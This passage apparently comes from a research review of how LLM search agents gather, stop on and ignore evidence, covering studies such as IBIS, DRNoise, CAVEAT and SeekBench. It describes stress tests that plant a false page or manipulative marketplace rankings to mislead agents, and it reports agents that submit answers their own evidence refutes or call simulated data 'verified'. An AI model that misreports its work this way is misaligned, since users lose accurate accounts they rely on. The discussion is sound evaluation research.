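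| Model | Searched again when results were irrelevant (%) | Opened a page when one was relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66 → 87 | 98 → 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 → 82 | 95 → 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 → 62 | 98 → 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 → 59 | 98 → 86 |
| GPT-4o | 4 → 25 | 100 → 92 |
| Qwen3-max | 26 → 41 | 98 → 97 |

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of about 15% to 30% on irrelevant results for almost all models. The individual figures range from 14 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 39 for GPT-4.1. Because the irrelevant results supported no answer, attachment to a belief can't easily explain the difference.

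The researchers also checked whether some quirk of the search results was responsible. In 91.9% of the cases that a model got right in only one version, it was right as an observer. The researchers tried to predict these reversals from 18 surface features, such as the number of results, the length of the snippets and the words they shared with the query. They did no better than chance at predicting which cases would reverse or in which direction.

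That check covers the results but not the format of the conversation. In the observer version, the model hasn't called any tool yet, so it may search simply because that is how it normally begins. The reminder about adjusting the query suggests that someone has already searched, but the scoring counted any search call as correct, even if the new query was no better. A model that usually starts with a search would therefore appear objective.

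It would also explain the right-hand column, where observers opened fewer pages even when a page was worth opening. Zhang and colleagues interpret that column as inertia too, arguing that commitment to a query helps when the query is good, and either explanation fits. Observers still made better decisions overall. Across all 454 cases, GPT-4.1 was right 71% of the time as an observer and 56% with its "own" query.

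Qwen3-max wrote the queries, and the researchers inserted them into the other models' turns. IBIS therefore measures the effect of appearing to have searched, which could be weaker or stronger than the effect of actually searching.

Opening an unpromising page is sometimes the right choice. Zhang and colleagues describe a question whose answer lay deep inside a company's annual report, though the search snippet showed only the report's title and date. In ordinary use, however, following bad results seems to cause errors. The team manually checked a GPT-4.1 agent's runs on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The agent followed irrelevant results after 24.0% of its searches, which led to a wrong conclusion in 13.5% of the subtasks. These runs had no observer version, so the results can't show that inertia was the cause.

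### Ten steps down a dead end

Xiao and Yu tested a longer history, using the same kind of fictional worlds as their other experiments. In one world, the agent has to name the organization founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials. The right trail runs through four documents. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, Dagny Hollman led that delegation, Hollman left in 1951 to set up an organization in Harrowgate, and that organization was Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail, irrelevant to the answer, leads from the organizing committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics.

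In one group of runs, the researchers inserted ten searches along the wrong trail, with their results, into the conversation as if the agent had made them. They then told the agent to continue where it had left off and gave it twelve tool calls of its own. For comparison, a second group began with ten searches about unrelated people and organizations, with the same structure and almost exactly the same length. A third group had no history. An agent counted as changing strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

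Without a history, every model changed strategy in every run. Qwen3-Next did so in 87% of runs with the neutral history and only 23.5% with the dead end. The length of the history therefore accounts for 13 points of its fall, and the content for the other 63.5. Two dead-end steps were enough to cause a large drop. The other models always changed strategy after the neutral history, and the dead end had much less effect on them. It lowered the rate by 17.4 points for GLM-5, 15.0 for Claude Opus 5 and between 3.6 and 8.0 for five others, and had no effect on MiniMax M2.5. (Claude Fable 5 wasn't tested, because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories.)

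Matching the length was a good precaution, but the instruction to continue means something different in the two conditions. It suggests continuing with Ilsa Kalvane after the dead end, but suggests no particular direction after the neutral history. An agent might therefore stay on the wrong search path because the user seemed to ask it to. The measure also counts an agent as failing to change strategy if it answers immediately, and the wrong path ends at an organization that could be mistaken for the answer. Qwen3-Next may have answered too early as well as persisted with the wrong path.

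Another of their experiments suggests that stopping early matters. The agents did all the searching themselves, but the first five searches favoured documents from the dead end. Qwen3-Next reached a sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs, and it found the right trail in 24 of those. Opus 5 reached a sixth search in 199 runs and found the right trail in 85% of them. Most of Qwen3-Next's runs ended before it had a fair chance to leave the dead end. The runs that continued may not be typical, but they suggest that it can.

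### Long searches that go nowhere

Agents outside these small worlds do spend a great deal of effort on failed paths. *SearchAuditor* (2026) found that search agents rarely stop after going wrong and waste nearly half of their computation as a result. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), between 77% and 94% of search episodes added no new evidence.

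The second of these works argues that the agents are rational to keep searching, because they still lack the answer, and that they fail because their queries can't bring up the evidence. Lacking the answer is a good reason to keep searching, but not to keep writing the same sort of query. By the earlier arithmetic, a run of failures should make an agent more willing to try something different.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, saw something similar on a larger scale. They gave each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, even though their own automated reviews never recommended accepting their papers. Both finished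 with more than half their credits unspent, so a lack of money didn't stop them from starting again. But two runs aren't enough to show whether the agents were attached to their earlier work or had no better idea.

### Does it matter whose work it was?

IBIS suggests that models judge search results less well when the search seems to be their own. Xiao and Yu also tested the effect of apparent ownership, but detected none in any of ten models. They summarized the same dead-end steps as text and introduced the summary either as "the work you have done so far" or as a previous assistant's notes. For eight models, the results were close enough to rule out an effect of 5 points or more. Qwen3-Next changed strategy 8.0 points less often when the work was supposedly someone else's. Attachment to its own work would have the opposite effect, but the difference could be chance.

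The two studies conveyed ownership in different ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Xiao and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that the work was the model's own | A search call in the model's turn | A sentence saying so |
| Signal that it wasn't | Results in the user's message, with no search call | A sentence crediting another assistant |
| Where the earlier work appeared | Model's turn or user's message | User's message in both versions |
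| What the researchers measured | The very next tool call | Any productive search within the budget |

The results don't contradict each other. Xiao and Yu changed what the model was told about who did the work but left the work in the same place, while Zhang and colleagues changed where the work appeared. A model could ignore a sentence about who did the work and still be influenced by finding a search call in its own turn. Xiao and Yu also scored agents more leniently. An agent that opens two useless pages and then changes course fails on IBIS but counts as a success in their experiment. The two studies had no models in common.

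Other research supports the distinction between telling a model that it produced something and showing it as the model's own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged their own work more favourably when its place in the conversation implied that they had produced it, but that simply telling them so made little difference. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often missed errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they seemed to come from outside.

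*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an awkward exception. Google's Gemma 3 chose between two latitudes for a city, then reconsidered after receiving advice. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the prompt said that the first answer came from another model, the rates were nearly equal (33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden). The statement about whose answer it was clearly mattered, but the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to trust its answer less. The experiment also tested attachment to an answer, which may not work like attachment to a search path.

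The dead-end effect may not depend on the model having run the earlier searches itself. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models failed attempts at a problem, generated by a fixed set of models, and asked them to check each attempt before solving the problem afresh. With one failed attempt in context, gpt-oss-120B's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle fell from 77% to 57%, and its new solutions resembled the failed one. Success rates still fell substantially when models were told that the attempt was wrong. Ten searches about Ilsa Kalvane could likewise mislead a model, whoever ran them.

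The content of the history therefore best explains Xiao and Yu's result. It is still uncertain whether a search call in the model's own turn adds to the effect, because the observer version of IBIS also removed the sign that a search had taken place.

Researchers could test this by recording real dead-end searches by two models and giving each model both records. They would present each record either as tool calls in the model's own turns or as text in the user's message, and the prompt would attribute it to either the model or another assistant. Every version would show the queries and make clear that someone had already run them, and repeating an old query wouldn't count as a change of strategy. They would also need neutral records, to measure the effect of content, and some promising ones, to detect models that simply open more pages after a search call.

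If only the dead end's content matters, models should stay on the wrong search path about equally often in every version that contains that content. If apparent ownership matters, they should leave the path more often when the same record is moved into the user's message. If a model favors work it actually did, it should leave the path less often when the record is its own than when it is the other model's, even when both records appear in the same place under the same label.

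## Deciding that the evidence is enough

An agent on a good search path still has to decide when to stop and answer. Stopping too soon is the simplest way to miss contrary evidence, because the agent doesn't have to skip a headline or reject a page. Stopping soon after good news can still be unbiased, and it was the best rule for the agent with a prior of 0.8. Stopping is one-sided only if the agent accepts less evidence for one answer than its starting belief justifies. Psychologists have found one-sided stopping in people.

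### Good news needs less proof

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited longer before they accepted the result.

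They may have had a good reason to wait. Most people assume they don't have a rare deficiency, so if green means healthy, they expect the strip to turn green and think the test is slow when it stays white. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) raises the same problem about patients who seek a second opinion after a dire diagnosis, which is often also an unlikely one. The researchers designed a game to separate what people want from what they expect.

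In the game, 84 players watched televisions and telephones go past on a conveyor belt. They had to decide whether they were in a television factory, which sometimes made telephones, or a telephone factory, which sometimes made televisions. They could watch for as long as they liked, and they gained points for a right answer and lost points for a wrong one. Each player had also "invested" in one kind of factory, and gained points for being in that kind and lost points for being in the other, whatever they answered. Wishful answers therefore earned no extra points, and the researchers checked that players understood this.

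Players still favoured the kind of factory they had invested in, judging 53.7% of the factories they visited to be that kind, which was more than the true share. They watched fewer items before reaching the welcome conclusion, and needed a smaller share of those items to support it. They mistook a bad factory for a good one 31% of the time and a good one for a bad one 25% of the time. A second experiment with 92 people showed the same pattern.

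Gesiarz and colleagues then fitted a model much like Wald's sequential test, with one stopping limit for each conclusion. The version that fitted best had two biases. Players started slightly closer to the limit for the welcome conclusion, at 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint. Their beliefs also moved towards the right answer faster when that answer was the welcome one. Enough evidence will outweigh the first bias, which acts like a slightly favourable prior. The second is harder to correct because it affects how players treat every new item. It was also more common, appearing in 87% of players, compared with 62% for the first.

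People don't always favour good news, though. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* used the same game and found that people who felt threatened needed less evidence than a control group to conclude that they were in the bad factory. The threat did not change how much evidence they needed to conclude that they were in the good one.

The factory game is a good test because the evidence stays the same and only the player's stake in the answer changes. Most experiments on how agents decide when to stop gathering evidence have changed the evidence instead.

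### One false page

*DRNoise* (2026) tested what happens to an agent's search when one page offers an easy answer. Its 100 tasks are based on invented business records. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record contains the answer, so the agent has to combine a supplier directory, a list of certificate expiry dates, and the scheduled and actual delivery times to identify Brindle Components. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The researchers then added one short trade review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions, and left all the true records in place.

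The last column of this table covers only the tasks that a model solved without the false page. It gives the share of those tasks on which the model switched to the false answer when the page was included.

| Model | Right without the false page (%) | Right with it (%) | Switched to the false answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
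| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

Qwen3-32B lost the least accuracy only because it solved so few tasks to begin with.

The false page also made GPT-5.4 search less, reducing its average from 7.1 searches per task to 4.5. The share of runs in which it retrieved either complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. Every run with the false page still turned up at least one true record, but of the 68 tasks on which GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer in that test, it had retrieved a complete set of records in only 10.

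These averages cover every run with the false page, including the ones GPT-5.4 got right, so they don't directly show that the wrong answers came from the shorter searches. The researchers examined three of the failures in detail. Two were half as long as the matching run without the false page, but the third took nine searches instead of five.

A version of the test without a search gives better evidence that the search itself mattered. When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once, together with the false page, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly, including at least 59 of the 68 on which it had switched. The model could usually tell that the records refuted the review. But receiving all the records at once differs from searching in other ways, so we can't say how many of the 68 failures came from stopping early. In some runs, the agent gave the false answer even after retrieving a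 record that refuted it.

Stopping early may also have been reasonable. If most trade reviews that state a fact plainly are right, an agent that relies on them will avoid a lot of searching and seldom go wrong. In the main comparison, the only page that answered the question directly was false, so this habit could only do harm. The source had some effect on GPT-5.4, which switched on 84% of tasks when the claim came from the trade review and on 54% when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post. Presenting the claim as an official audit report made little difference (83%).

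The agent got the false answer from a document, so these results don't show it protecting a prior. The suppliers are invented, and it had no reason to favour Orison before it searched. Once it has read the review, Orison becomes its leading answer and the delivery records become contrary evidence, which is closer to avoidance. But an agent that stops as soon as any page answers its question would also search less. To distinguish avoidance from this kind of early stopping, we would need to know how long the agent searches when the easy answer is true. In one test, *DRNoise* replaced one set of records with a true report, and GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present rose from 12% to 63%. The paper doesn't give search lengths for that test.

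### How small chances of stopping add up

*DRNoise* includes a mathematical model of how an agent can be fully competent and still fail this often. Suppose an agent has read the review and needs three more records to refute it: one that gives Orison's supplier code, one that says when a shipment was due and one that says when it arrived. Before each search, there is some probability s that the agent decides it has seen enough and answers "Orison". If it keeps going through all m steps, it sees the contradiction and answers correctly. The probability that it never stops early is (1 − s)^m, so the probability of the false answer is:

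P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and m = 3, this is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so an agent that is four times as likely to continue as to stop at each step will give the false answer about half the time. If refuting the claim takes six steps, the figure rises to 74%. Without the review, the same agent has no answer to stop with, so it keeps searching until it finds the right one. It would score 100% on the original tasks and about 50% with that one page added. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using up the budget it has.

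This version assumes that every search finds the next record. If only half of them do, each failed search gives the agent another opportunity to stop. Each time it decides whether to continue, it has a 0.2 chance of stopping, a 0.4 chance of continuing and finding the record (0.8 × 0.5), and a 0.4 chance of continuing and finding nothing. The probability that it finds the record before stopping is therefore 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Even with an unlimited budget, it finds three successive records only 30% of the time and gives the false answer the other 70%.

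The model shows what could happen, and the researchers didn't estimate s or m for any real agent. With three steps, s would have to be about 0.42 to produce GPT-5.4's switching rate of 80%. This estimate assumes that every failure came from stopping early, which the detailed cases contradict.

The agent in this model misses the evidence against Orison only because it stops too readily once it has an answer. It has no bias against contrary evidence. It is equally likely to stop whether the last record helped or hurt Orison's case, and it accepts the refutation if it reaches it.

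### Searching a source that has stopped working

Agents can also fail to stop when they should. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions that required two facts, and a search tool that the researchers could break so that it returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. Each agent could take up to eight actions, including its answer. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result had been useful. They used a copy so that the question wouldn't affect the original agent's search.

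The agents recognized the problem. They called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. They didn't simply call everything useless, since most models recognized a relevant paragraph as useful 77–98% of the time when they first found it. (Qwen2.5-7B managed only 57%.) Yet most of them kept searching. This table shows how often an agent answered at any point after it had judged five results in a row useless:

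| Model | Answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 122 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 282 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 292 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 284 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 284 |

In nearly all the other cases, the agent searched until it ran out of actions and gave no answer. Answering from memory would often have been better. When the researchers made Haiku answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of its 284 questions. The three smallest models would have been right 15–17% of the time if they had answered then, but continuing to search succeeded at most 7% of the time. These figures are for a tool that had failed permanently, which the agents couldn't know.

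An agent might reasonably keep searching if it thinks the next search could work. The researchers asked copies of the smaller models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of success if it continued, which would explain its behaviour. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

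The agents had another excuse for not stopping, because their instructions mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor that a missing answer would count as wrong. An agent that believes searching carries no penalty has no reason to stop, as Good's theorem implies. When the researchers stated the limit, told the agents they could answer from memory and showed how many actions remained, the three smallest models did answer, but mostly with their last action. When the limit was 16, they typically waited until the sixteenth. Waiting is sensible if searches carry no penalty, but these models still waited until their last action when the researchers also deducted 0.05 points per search, against 1 point for a right answer.

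### Separating evidence from time

It is surprisingly hard to check whether an agent stops because of the evidence. If a tool is broken from the start, the number of useless results rises with every step. An agent that answers more often after four or five useless results than after one or two may therefore be responding to the results, or only to the number of steps it has taken. For example, an agent that always answers with its sixth action, whatever it has found, would show the same pattern.

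Zhang, Wan and colleagues avoid this by comparing searches that have reached the same step, which they call a time-matched contrast. Suppose there are two groups of searches, and each search has produced five results. In the first group, the agent judged all five useless. In the second, it judged only the second result useful, so its latest run of useless results is three. If the agent now answers in 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, the contrast is +0.20, and the longer run of failures seems to have made it stop. If only the number of steps affects when it stops, it will answer equally often in both groups and the contrast will be zero. The researchers combined these comparisons over several steps and left out the last action, when the agent has to answer or give up.

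Without help, the four open models were slightly less likely to stop after an unbroken run of failures. The contrast was between −0.11 and −0.02, and it was also negative for all four on 300 new questions. Their behavior may be partly sensible, because an agent that found something useful earlier has more to answer with. In a separate analysis that allowed for this, each additional useless result lowered the smaller models' chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

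Claude Sonnet 5 did better. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they compared a tool that was broken from the start with one that broke at the third result. At the same step, Sonnet answered 12 percentage points more often when the tool had been broken from the start. It still used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where, in a parallel run, it had judged five results in a row useless.

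Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop searching much sooner, but not at better times. With reasoning on, it answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool was broken, up from 11% with reasoning off. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions. Its time-matched contrast was close to zero (+0.01), though the estimate was imprecise. The same model can therefore search for too long or too briefly depending on this setting, and we can learn little from either behavior about how it weighs evidence.

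These experiments can't show whether agents avoid contrary evidence, because a useless result supports no answer. They do show that a long search isn't a sign that an agent is open to contrary evidence, since it may keep searching only because nothing has prompted it to stop.

### Other signals that end a search

Agents also answer when they haven't found good enough evidence. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied 28,493 traces from small search agents for the SeekBench benchmark. They used GPT-4.1-mini to label whether each set of search results was clear and whether it was sufficient. They counted an agent as answering too soon if no set of search results in its trace was both clear and sufficient.

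Qwen2.5-7B answered too soon, without good evidence, in 63.1% of its traces, or 51.1% when its prompt included examples. Four agents trained to search by reinforcement learning did so in 35.3% on average. An appendix gives 76.5% for the trained agents, but this doesn't match the main results or the appendix's own breakdown, in which they range from 22.6% to 46.1%. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without any. Search-R1 was the least likely to answer too soon, but the most likely to find good evidence and still not answer, which it did in 18.7% of traces.

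These percentages are rough, because the labels compare each set of results with the agent's query instead of the user's question. If a question has two parts, a page that settles the first part counts as good evidence, but two incomplete pages that together settle the whole question don't. But Shao and colleagues also found a pattern similar to the one with the broken tool. Agents that had already found good evidence answered at about the same time as those that hadn't.

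*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models learn to decide when to stop from superficial signals rather than from the evidence. In its main experiment, a simulated doctor questions a patient, and a second model decides after each answer whether there is enough information for a diagnosis. The researchers knew roughly when there was enough because they had measured how often a diagnostic model got the right answer at each point in the conversation.

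An untrained Qwen2.5-3B rarely chose to stop, however much the patient had revealed. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples of stopping and continuing, it stopped more often as the conversation got longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said. Neither version did much better than a rule that always stops after a fixed number of questions, and on a separate set of skin conditions both did worse. Liu and colleagues point out that a model could learn to stop when a conversation is long or when the last answer sounds confident, since either can coincide with having enough information. Their evidence about length comes from only three example conversations, and they didn't test confidence separately. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 was less likely to adopt a hedged claim from a forum post, which is consistent with the idea about confidence, but the post was also a less credible source.

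The order of results can also lead even a strong recent model to stop searching early. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had agents shop in simulated online marketplaces where exactly one product best met the user's request. Agents bought that product in 78.6% of runs when the site was neutral, and in 17.3% when the site promoted other products through adverts, rankings and similar tactics. In the hardest version, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol with a high reasoning setting found the best product in 90% of runs on the neutral site and in none of 50 runs on the site that promoted other products. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable.

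Stopping at the first acceptable option works reasonably well if the first page is a fair sample of what's available. Here, the shop had chosen the products on that page to serve its own interests. The agent did not start out favouring the promoted products, and it would presumably have stopped just as early if the shop had put the best one first.

### Whether the side matters

None of these experiments shows that when an agent stops gathering evidence depends on which side the evidence favours. To show that, researchers would have to test agents as the factory game tested people, keeping the evidence fixed and changing which answer the agent prefers. These studies changed what the agent could find, whether its tool worked or how a shop arranged its products. They show a different fault, which is that agents' decisions to stop are often poorly matched to the evidence.

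A habit of searching until a page offers something that looks like an answer, and then stopping, would explain several of the results. An agent with this habit would believe a false trade review and buy from the first page of a shop. It would also keep querying a broken tool, because the tool never returns anything that looks like an answer. The habit doesn't explain why some agents in SeekBench answered without good evidence, or why Qwen3-32B often answered from memory when reasoning.

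Stopping at the first page that seems to answer the question doesn't inherently favor any answer, but it may do so in practice. If an agent writes its queries around what it already believes, that page will usually agree with it, and the agent will stop before finding any contrary evidence, just as it would if it were avoiding that evidence. The two kinds of agent should behave differently when the first direct answer contradicts what they believe. An agent that simply stops at the first answer would accept it, while an avoidant agent would keep looking for a page that supports its belief, and for longer than its confidence in that belief could justify.

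## Evidence found but not used

An agent may open the traders' page, read that takings fell by a fifth, and still tell the user that the closure did no harm. It isn't obvious whether this counts as information avoidance.

Golman and colleagues would count finding evidence but not using it as avoidance, since they include biased interpretation as a form of avoidance. They review an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995) in which people read the papers of a legal case, predicted the judge's decision for money, and then negotiated as plaintiff or defendant. Everyone read the same papers, but people who learned their side before reading were far more biased than those who learned it afterwards. Having a stake changed how they interpreted the evidence, and it can also change whether someone looks at evidence at all.

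An agent that finds evidence but doesn't use it may be handling information badly rather than avoiding it, since it didn't turn anything down. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, a 2026 study of agents using a chemistry simulator, compared two versions of the tool. One pasted the simulator's report into the agent's context, and the other gave the agent a table of contents and let it look up the lines it wanted. Agents computed the correct value about as often in both versions, but answered with it less often when they had to look it up. A wish to avoid the value can't easily explain that difference, because only the way of reading the report had changed. Poor handling also needs a different fix from avoidance, because making an agent open more pages won't help if it ignores the ones it has already read.

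Under the behavioural definition, ignoring a page counts as avoidance only if the agent would have used an equally good page that supported its view. The definition therefore excludes carelessness, such as when an agent overlooks half of the pages it reads whether or not they support its view.

### Labelling a trace

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of three models as scientific agents in eight domains. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown chemicals. To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and mark the links between steps, such as a result that informs a judgement or contradicts a hypothesis.

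In one trace, an agent has to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms sit in each kind of position:

| What happens | Label |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes that the molecule is an isopropyl ester | Hypothesis |
| It simulates the spectrum of that ester | Test |
| The simulation shows six hydrogens where the real sample shows three | Evidence |
| The agent writes that the molecule therefore isn't an isopropyl ester | Judgement |
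| It decides that simulations can be wrong and submits the isopropyl ester | Judgement, then commitment |

The agent never proposes a different molecule in the trace, which the researchers call "contradiction without repair". The agent's excuse is poor because, although a simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, the number of hydrogens follows directly from the proposed structure.

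### What the percentages count

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, never updated a hypothesis in 71%, and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26%. These figures don't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence.

The 68% includes every trace in which the agent left at least one result unused, even if that result didn't count against its answer. An agent that used each result 95% of the time would still leave at least one unused in 64% of traces with twenty results. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, ignored at least one result in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for gpt-oss-120b. The other two figures include traces in which the agent had no reason to update because nothing refuted its hypothesis, as when its first guess was right.

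Contradiction without repair, a closer measure of unused evidence, occurred in 23% of traces for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for gpt-oss-120b. Claude revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of traces, GPT-4o in 21% and gpt-oss-120b in 13%. A trace can contain both behaviors, but Claude seems to have responded to contrary evidence more often than it let a contradiction stand.

The rate of ignored evidence was also higher in routine workflows, such as setting up a simulation (82%), than in tasks that required the agent to form and test hypotheses (60%). If agents ignored evidence mainly to protect their beliefs, the rate should have been higher where they had a hypothesis to protect. Some of the gap may come from the labelling rules, which counted every tool response as evidence, so a message confirming that a file had been saved could count as ignored. Routine workflows probably produce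 more of these messages. Given this comparison, belief protection is unlikely to be the main cause, but it could still explain some of the 60%.

### How far to trust the labels

The percentages come from 626 labelled traces, not from all 25,000 runs. Three experts checked 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels. However, they seem to have reviewed labels Claude had already made, which is a poor way to find links it missed, and the study counts a missing link as ignored evidence. Claude had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure about, and it read the traces about twenty messages at a time, so it could miss a result that the agent used much later. Both would make agents seem to ignore more evidence than they did. Claude also labelled some of its own traces.

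The paper's appendix also contradicts itself. According to its text, Claude revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 4% of traces and GPT-4o did so in 1%, but its table lists 41% and 21%. The headline figure of 26% is consistent with the table.

A trace also records only what the agent writes. An agent might use a result without mentioning it, or comment on a result that has no effect on its answer. To tell whether a result affected the answer, researchers would have to change the result and see whether the answer changed. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

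### Overlooked or set aside

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for contrary evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In one case, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

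These numbers exaggerate the problem because the sample includes only failures, which leaves out runs where contrary evidence led the agents to the right answer. Here too, a language model did the labelling, and no human checked the labels. Still, the agents failed to mention contrary evidence about twice as often as they acknowledged it, which suggests that they mostly overlook it rather than find reasons to reject it.

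Agents overlook helpful evidence in much the same way. When *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* planted solutions where agents would see them, its automated judge found no run in which an agent rejected a solution as a possible trap. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the solutions it saw from 18% to 46% on command-line tasks. If the agent were deliberately avoiding the solutions, more reasoning shouldn't make it use them more often.

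*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) suggests one way that agents overlook evidence. It examined 100 cases in which agents doing simulated household tasks neglected a new observation, and probed what they believed at each stage. The agents had no strong belief before acting. They formed a strong, incorrect one after acting but before seeing the result, perhaps because they assumed the action had worked. The observation did not correct it. They had held the belief for only one step, so they seem to have failed to update rather than defended an established prior.

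### Believing what one judges unjustified

Runs in which agents acknowledge contrary evidence and carry on anyway are harder to explain. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can check a suggested answer and explicitly reject it, yet the suggestion can still determine its final answer. This resembles what philosophers call epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that an AI agent could be in this state and could even do better because of it.

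Suppose an agent correctly concludes that a program has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error. The agent accepts the warning when it assesses its own work, but still believes the flaw exists. Agolli objects to the natural rule that an agent should give up any conclusion it judges unjustified, because the process by which it keeps or drops conclusions may use information that its self-assessment lacks.

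In Agolli's example, the agent has received such warnings about 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion gains a point and keeping an unsound one loses a point, so dropping everything scores 0 and keeping everything scores −800. The agent also has an internal signal, such as a feeling of confidence in a person, that is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. Keeping only those 140 conclusions scores 50. If the agent's self-assessment can't use the signal and relies only on the reviewer's record, the agent will judge that it should drop all 140. It is then akratic every time it keeps a conclusion, but it scores higher than an agent that follows its self-assessment.

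The arithmetic is right, but it depends on having a very good signal. Unsound conclusions outnumber sound ones by nine to one, so the signal must be more than nine times as likely to accompany a sound conclusion as an unsound one. A signal present for 80% of the sound conclusions and 10% of the unsound ones is only eight times as likely, so it would score −10, and the agent should then drop every conclusion.

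Agolli's argument also requires the signal to track sound reasoning, influence which conclusions the agent keeps, and be inaccessible to the self-assessment. Two studies provide some evidence for parts of this. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its answer predicted whether it would change that answer after contrary advice. Orgad and colleagues (2025), whom Agolli also cites, trained a classifier on a model's internal states to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The classifier scored 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model itself, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But both studies concern whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Agolli accepts that no current system has been shown to meet all the conditions.

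It is also hard to establish that an agent holds both beliefs. A model may defend an answer under one prompt and criticize it under another without believing either. Agolli would look for an agent that relies on the conclusion in its later work while its doubts affect what it reports or checks. The agent with the isopropyl ester doesn't clearly qualify, because by the time it submitted its answer, it had persuaded itself that the evidence supported the ester. That is closer to biased interpretation.

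Agolli's cases also involve warnings about the agent's reasoning, whereas the traders' page is evidence about the street. If an agent read that page, concluded that its view was no longer justified and kept the view anyway, it would be akratic, but it wouldn't have avoided the evidence, because it would have understood the page.

### When an agent should keep its answer

Sometimes an agent is right to read contrary evidence and answer as before. Suppose the traders' association wants the street reopened to cars. It would report a fall in takings 90% of the time if the closure had done harm, and 60% of the time if it hadn't. Its report is then only 1.5 times as likely if there was harm, so it is weak evidence. An independent audit that would report a fall 90% of the time if there was harm and 5% of the time if there wasn't is much stronger, with a ratio of 18. Bayes' rule divides the odds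 on "no harm" by these ratios:

| Confidence in "no harm" before reading | After the traders' report | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 18% |
| 95% | 93% | 51% |

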